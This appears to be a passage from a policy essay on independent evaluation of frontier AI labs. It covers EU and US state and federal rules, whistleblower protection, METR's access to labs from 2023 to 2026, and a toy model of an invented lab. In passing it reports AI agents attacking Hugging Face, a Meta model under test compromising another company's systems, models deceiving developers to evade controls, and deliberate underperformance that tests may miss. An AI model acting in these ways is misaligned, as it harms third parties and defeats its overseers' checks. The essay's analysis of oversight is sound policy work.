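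Most of the rules now in force or on the way cover some of the supporting arrangements and leave out others.

| Rule | What is binding, and from when | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories commit to outside evaluation; the underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and enforcement powers in August 2026 | Accreditation; independent selection of evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, since January 2026 | Required audits; power to stop a release |
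| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027; yearly audits from January 2028 | Accreditation; independent selection of auditors; power to stop a release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reports, from January 2027 | Required audits; power to stop a release |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state must set criteria for verifiers by January 2028 and keep a register of auditors | Any duty on labs to be audited |
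| White House Accord | Nothing legally binding; signed in September 2026 | Enforcement |

The EU code comes closest to combining outside evaluation with commitments on how a company manages risk internally. Signatories agree to both, and must assign responsibility for managing severe risks at every level of the company. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can test models itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the market.

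Even the code lets a lab go without outside evaluators in some cases. One is when the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. Another is when the lab searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but a lab that offers unattractive terms is also more likely to find nobody and so qualify for it.

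DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar except for Illinois's audits. All three require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's law also creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

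The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, requires the auditor to have relevant expertise and to assess whether the lab has given its senior safety staff real authority. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the lab may require the auditor to read those documents on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a redacted version and explain the redactions.

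The lab still chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. That version of the bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract, like the ones between Accenture and the labs, would count.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must have an audit, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of an offender's yearly revenue. The fine alone is a weak reason for a developer to commission a $4 million audit that would expose a costly problem.

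The reporting rules are also narrower than they may seem. Under the engrossed text, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under most of the definition, an incident counts only if it involves death, injury or very large damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could still be disputing whether it met those conditions well after the 72-hour deadline.

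California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by setting rules for evaluators without requiring labs to hire them. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" and can suspend or end their designation, for example over conflicts of interest. These organizations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. If someone sues a lab over harm its AI caused, a court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

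Illinois requires audits but does not accredit the auditors. California accredits auditors, though it does not require audits, so a lab could choose a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit. However, Illinois's duty begins on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so labs may have to hire their first auditors before California has designated any.

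The White House Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which can act on what the auditor finds. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. A company that ignores it breaks no law, though doing so could still influence investors or customers who notice.

### What whistleblower laws cover

SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The protection covers dangers arising from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no other law, which is useful because much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

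The law protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engrossed Illinois bill defines "covered employee" the same way. A product engineer who notices a group of agents running without monitoring may fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law may protect her, but mainly if she reports something she believes is illegal.

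SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or certain colleagues who can investigate. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who confides in an embedded assessor may have less protection than one who reports to the attorney general. Labs and evaluators could close this gap with a contract in which the lab promises not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions honestly.

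Even good legal protection mostly takes effect after an employee has been harmed. If she loses her job, she may win compensation, but perhaps only after a few years. The law therefore complements the assessors' access to logs, which can help keep her from being identified.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would supply several of the missing arrangements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would license verifiers and could set minimum requirements for labs' safety frameworks. Large developers would need an annual audit. A licensed verifier would also continuously assess the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and would have access to their unredacted records at any time.

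A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend a model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the secretary would need new findings to renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

These powers would apply before a model had any customers, unlike most current American rules. But the secretary could use them only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom, a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier (Fathom, 2026). The summary also gives the verifier a deadline but mentions none for the secretary's response. The secretary could still act too late, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. They also had strong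 powers, but were still preparing to use them when the bank failed.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft that included both audits and whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section. If Congress passed only this bill, verifiers would have a legal right to a lab's records, but employees might have no new federal protection for telling verifiers which records to ask for.

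As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. A single standard would save scarce auditors from repeating the same work for several states. But the bill could displace state rules before the federal ones work, since the Commerce Department would need at least several months to write them.

The bill is not law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Trahan, outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws in force and let officials order companies to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would meet Fathom's main objection. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes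 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she hadn't released the full text.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed before the new session opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

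### Who will do the evaluating

A law can require audits before enough auditors have been trained to do them. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. If ten labs each hosted two teams of that size, they would need 120 evaluators with rare skills, many of whom could earn far more working for a lab. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors. These protect independence but make it harder to recruit from the labs, where most of the expertise is.

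Some lawmakers want the government to do more of the evaluation. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would generally have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. So a shortage of government reviewers would lead to unreviewed releases, much as a shortage of private evaluators can under the EU code.

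Evaluators also have to be paid, and every source of money has a drawback. METR relies on donations rather than fees from labs, but donations may not cover evaluating every lab every year. Illinois and California allow the assessed company to pay, as the factories in Gujarat did. Free computing is a less obvious form of support. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, points out that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using a model from the same family as those that took part. A levy on all large developers could pay for evaluators without letting any one company choose them.

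Fathom favours competition between licensed verifiers, with the government revoking the licences of those whose work fails in practice. Competition should encourage better methods, but it can also reward the least demanding verifier. Because disasters are rare, they are a poor way to distinguish good verifiers from bad ones. Suppose each client of a good verifier has a 1% chance of a disaster per year, and each client of a bad verifier has a 3% chance. If each verifier has five clients, the good one has an 86% chance of a clean record after three years (0.99¹⁵), but the bad one still has a 63% chance (0.97¹⁵).

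Somebody therefore has to check the verifiers' work directly. Brundage and colleagues model this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors chose many of those audits because they looked risky, so the figure overstates how common bad audits are. Still, accreditation doesn't seem to guarantee careful work, even in a profession with long-established standards and tens of thousands of trained people.

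## Adopting one practice first or several together

No lab can have every supporting arrangement in place before its next launch, because new laws and a body of trained auditors will take years. A lab can bring in an outside evaluator now and add the rest later, or wait until it can introduce several arrangements at once.

### The case for starting with one practice

Outsiders can do some evaluation without the lab's help. They can test a model through its public interface, or download published weights and train them further. In June 2025 METR reported on six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which it had tested without either company's involvement. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as good at working by themselves as the leading models of late 2024.

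This approach can't cover unreleased models or show how a lab uses its models internally. METR also spent only about one working day per model trying to bring out its abilities, and warned that its methods could miss deliberate underperformance by a model. Uninvited evaluators also need some arrangements in place. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted legal protection for them. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's API, since it also affects every company that builds on the API.

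Another argument for starting small is that a weak evaluation exposes what is missing and creates pressure to supply it. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the model that a reliable judgement would require access to the final version and the ability to fine-tune, and that the testers had neither.

But a lab can publish such a list and then ignore it. Two years later METR was still complaining that it had too little time to test models, in this case OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Exposing a gap puts pressure on a lab only if customers, governments or the lab's own staff insist on closing it.

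Waiting to adopt every practice together can also mean adopting none. Charnock and colleagues want labs to begin embedded assessments now. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews as an interim substitute, though not as an equivalent. Evaluators also learn from early attempts what a good contract should contain, which is hard to work out in advance.

A lab without an evaluator can still improve its logs and give somebody authority to halt a launch, and both will help it act on its own tests. Inviting an evaluator immediately is therefore justified only if evaluation is a better use of the next few months than those preparations, not just better than doing nothing.

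### The case for adopting several together

A practice adopted alone can lead people to mistake a weak check for a strong one. After METR's 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude, some people believed that it had audited the models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that the tests were informal pilots under a nondisclosure agreement. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the release.

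A simple calculation shows when false assurance outweighs the benefit of an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation stops a share c of dangerous models. People relax after a clean report, so each dangerous model that gets through does more harm than it would have done otherwise, by a proportion g. Total harm is then

(1 − c)(1 + g)

times what it would have been without the evaluation. The evaluation makes things worse if g is greater than c/(1 − c). If it stops 30% of dangerous models, a 43% increase in harm from each of the others is enough to cancel the benefit. If it stops 80%, the increase would have to be 400%.

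An evaluator can reduce this risk with little effort by stating the limits of its work. In its post on GPT-4.5, for example, METR (2025) thought large risks unlikely, but said it based this belief mainly on its general understanding of current models and that its tests weren't sufficient to rule such risks out. This doesn't always work, though. OpenAI had published the limits of the GPT-4 tests, and people still mistook the tests for an audit.

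Isolated evaluations can also take up scarce evaluators' time. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-release testing and research to embedded work. If a lab isn't ready to act on a report, those staff could do more good elsewhere.

On the other hand, demand for evaluations can increase the supply of evaluators. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) said each of METR's three main projects could use about $5 million in the following year. METR's *Updates* records that it then raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Training people takes time even with more money, but an evaluation organization that turned down every imperfect engagement would have had less experience to show donors and recruits.

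Weak terms may become the norm if early evaluators accept them. Once a lab has the right to approve one evaluator's report, it will probably ask the next evaluator for the same right. But evaluators can use a successful first project to negotiate better terms for the second, and a lab that now trusts them has less reason to refuse.

Finally, a lab can easily drop a practice that nothing else depends on. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI could end its arrangement with METR if it disliked the findings. Labs may also have good reason to withdraw. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments expose participating labs to legal and reputational risks that labs that refuse avoid.

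Adopting several practices together doesn't by itself keep a company from abandoning them, because it can drop several voluntary commitments as freely as one. A law or binding contract makes withdrawal harder, even if it covers only one practice. Practices adopted together may still last longer if several teams come to rely on them, as the Indian weaving experiment tentatively suggested.

### METR's access from 2023 to 2026

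METR's history with the labs is a partial test of these arguments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. The report on GPT-4 and Claude is dated March 2023, and the next is dated August 2024. Public information in 2024 suggested that METR had not been given special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support, which may help explain why the access lapsed. The early tests were easy to drop, as critics of adopting one practice in isolation would expect.

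Access later returned but didn't grow steadily. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, and OpenAI also shared some of its own test results. Two months later, the tests of o3 and o4-mini were hurried. In August, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of METR's questions for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

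As a condition of this deeper access, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's GPT-5 report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said no other report on its website had required this kind of approval. The access gave METR better evidence, but the approval requirement took away some of its independence.

The approval right did not become standard. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it asked for assurances similar to those on the GPT-5 checklist, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. When METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, none of the four companies had the right to approve METR's public report.

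Those terms were still weak in other ways. Any company could leave silently until it approved METR's use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether another company started and withdrew. METR also said its need for good working relationships had influenced its judgement. It needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

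Even so, METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that broader analysis and deeper access allowed METR to put limits on the risk in this assessment without the caveats that previous projects had needed. This supports the view that access and information are more valuable together, though METR also had three more years to improve its methods.

### Whether the early tests led to the later access

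The embedded work of 2026 came after three years of weaker arrangements, but those arrangements may not have caused it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the public pressure that followed could also explain why labs allowed it.

Some of the important steps came before the attack, so the attack can't explain them. METR wrote in its autumn 2025 progress report that company-wide risk assessment had grown out of its model evaluations, and that the GPT-5 evaluation had inspired it to extend the work across the industry. The assessment of four companies and the embedded pilot at Anthropic also took place months before the attack.

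METR explains its plans better than it explains why the labs agreed to them. An Anthropic employee proposed the embedded pilot separately, so it didn't result directly from the risk assessment. Earlier cooperation may have made that employee trust METR, but METR doesn't say so.

The chief executives' pledges fit the other explanation better. METR called for independent investigations with broad access in response to the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. On 4 September, three state lawmakers urged the leading companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI made their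 pledges eight days later.

The two explanations are compatible. METR's investigators were inside OpenAI by the end of July, less than three weeks after the attack began. An unfamiliar organisation would probably have needed longer to agree on terms and pass security checks. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, much as METR had done at Anthropic in March. The attack may have made OpenAI more willing to let outsiders in, while the earlier work meant that it already knew people to work with and had a format to copy.

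A third possible cause is that models became able to work alone for longer. This gave labs more reason to want outside scrutiny and also made serious incidents more likely. Early tests, incidents and deeper access could then have increased together even if none of them caused the others.

Dated records of the negotiations would help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI was already discussing embedded access with METR before July, the attack at most sped up the process. If they began discussing it only afterwards, the attack probably mattered more.

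Comparing labs could also help. Google and Meta both took part in the spring assessment, and METR's public list includes no model from either. Charnock and colleagues describe a later incident at Meta, in which a model under test compromised another company's systems, but none at Google. If Meta gives evaluators deep access sooner than Google does, that would be some evidence that incidents prompt labs to give access. OpenAI also had an incident but had worked with METR for years, so if Meta takes longer than OpenAI, that would suggest that earlier work with evaluators speeds access. Neither comparison would be conclusive, because the attack on Hugging Face put pressure on every lab.

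If labs let the new arrangements lapse when public attention fades, as they apparently did after 2023, public pressure was probably the main reason labs kept them up.

### Three orders at an invented lab

Cedar, an invented lab with a few hundred staff, releases a model every four months. It can spare six people to set up safety arrangements, and they need the full four months to set up any one of these properly:

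- an outside evaluation with good access
- decision rights, held by a safety officer outside the product team who can halt a launch
- monitoring of the first release stage, with a way to withdraw the model

Suppose each new model has one serious flaw, and that dealing with it in time is worth 100. Let f be the chance that someone finds the flaw before release, m the chance that monitoring reveals it during the first stage if nobody has found it by then, and d the chance that Cedar acts on what it learns. The expected value is

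100 × d × [1 − (1 − f)(1 − m)].

The part in square brackets is the chance that Cedar finds the flaw at all. At first Cedar has only its own tests, so f is 0.3, m is 0 and d is 0.3, giving a value of 9. The evaluator raises f to 0.9, decision rights raise d to 0.9, and monitoring raises m to 0.6. If Cedar works on small versions of all three together, it gets a third of each improvement before each release.

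| Order | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, decision rights, monitoring | 27 (no decision rights or monitoring) | 81 (no monitoring) | 86.4 |
| Decision rights, evaluator, monitoring | 27 (no evaluator or monitoring) | 81 (no monitoring) | 86.4 |
| A small version of everything | 30 (all three present but weak) | 57.4 (all three still incomplete) | 86.4 |

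The first release is worth the same whether Cedar starts with the evaluator or with decision rights, because Cedar is initially as likely to find a flaw as to act on one. In general, the release is worth 90 × d if Cedar starts with the evaluator and 90 × f if it starts with decision rights, where d is its initial chance of acting on a flaw it finds and f is its initial chance of finding one. Cedar should therefore start with the practice that raises the lower chance. If its own tests found half of all flaws, starting with decision rights would be worth 45 and starting with the evaluator would still be worth 27.

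The formula leaves out some differences between the two. If Cedar starts with the evaluator, the first report goes to people who don't have to answer it, and Cedar can still advertise that outsiders tested the model. If it starts with decision rights, its safety officer has to rely on Cedar's own tests and will miss whatever they miss, but the public won't be misled by an outside endorsement. By the second release, the evaluator will have someone to report to. This favours decision rights when the two are otherwise close.

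Doing a small version of everything is the best choice for the first release and the worst for the second, but some arrangements lose more than others when scaled down. Cedar could appoint a safety officer and write down a few launch limits in a week or two, and this might provide much of the benefit of the full arrangement. If it raised d to 0.7 at once, the first release would be worth 42. A small evaluation may be less useful. AISI expected even its lightest tests to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and thought them less accurate than its fuller tests. Cedar should therefore appoint the officer early, even if its main project is something else.

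Staged release depends on decision rights in the same way. If Cedar starts with the evaluator, then adds monitoring and leaves decision rights until last, the second release is worth only 28.8, barely more than the first, because Cedar has two good ways of finding flaws but usually doesn't act on them. If it starts with decision rights and then adds monitoring, the second release is worth 64.8 without an outside evaluator. A lab that can't find a suitable evaluator can therefore still benefit from a staged release. The formula may understate d for staged release, since managers may find it harder to ignore a problem that customers are already having.

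Cedar also has to decide which uses of a model these arrangements cover. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends more emphasis on earlier testing and forecasting instead of more tests just before release. The safety officer's authority should therefore cover internal use as well as public launches.

Starting with one practice is reasonable only if Cedar can recover from mistakes it makes while the others are missing. It usually can if it hosts the model, but not if it publishes the weights. Cedar needs both a good evaluation and someone with authority to act on it before the first release if it publishes the weights, or if a single failure of a hosted model could cause a disaster.
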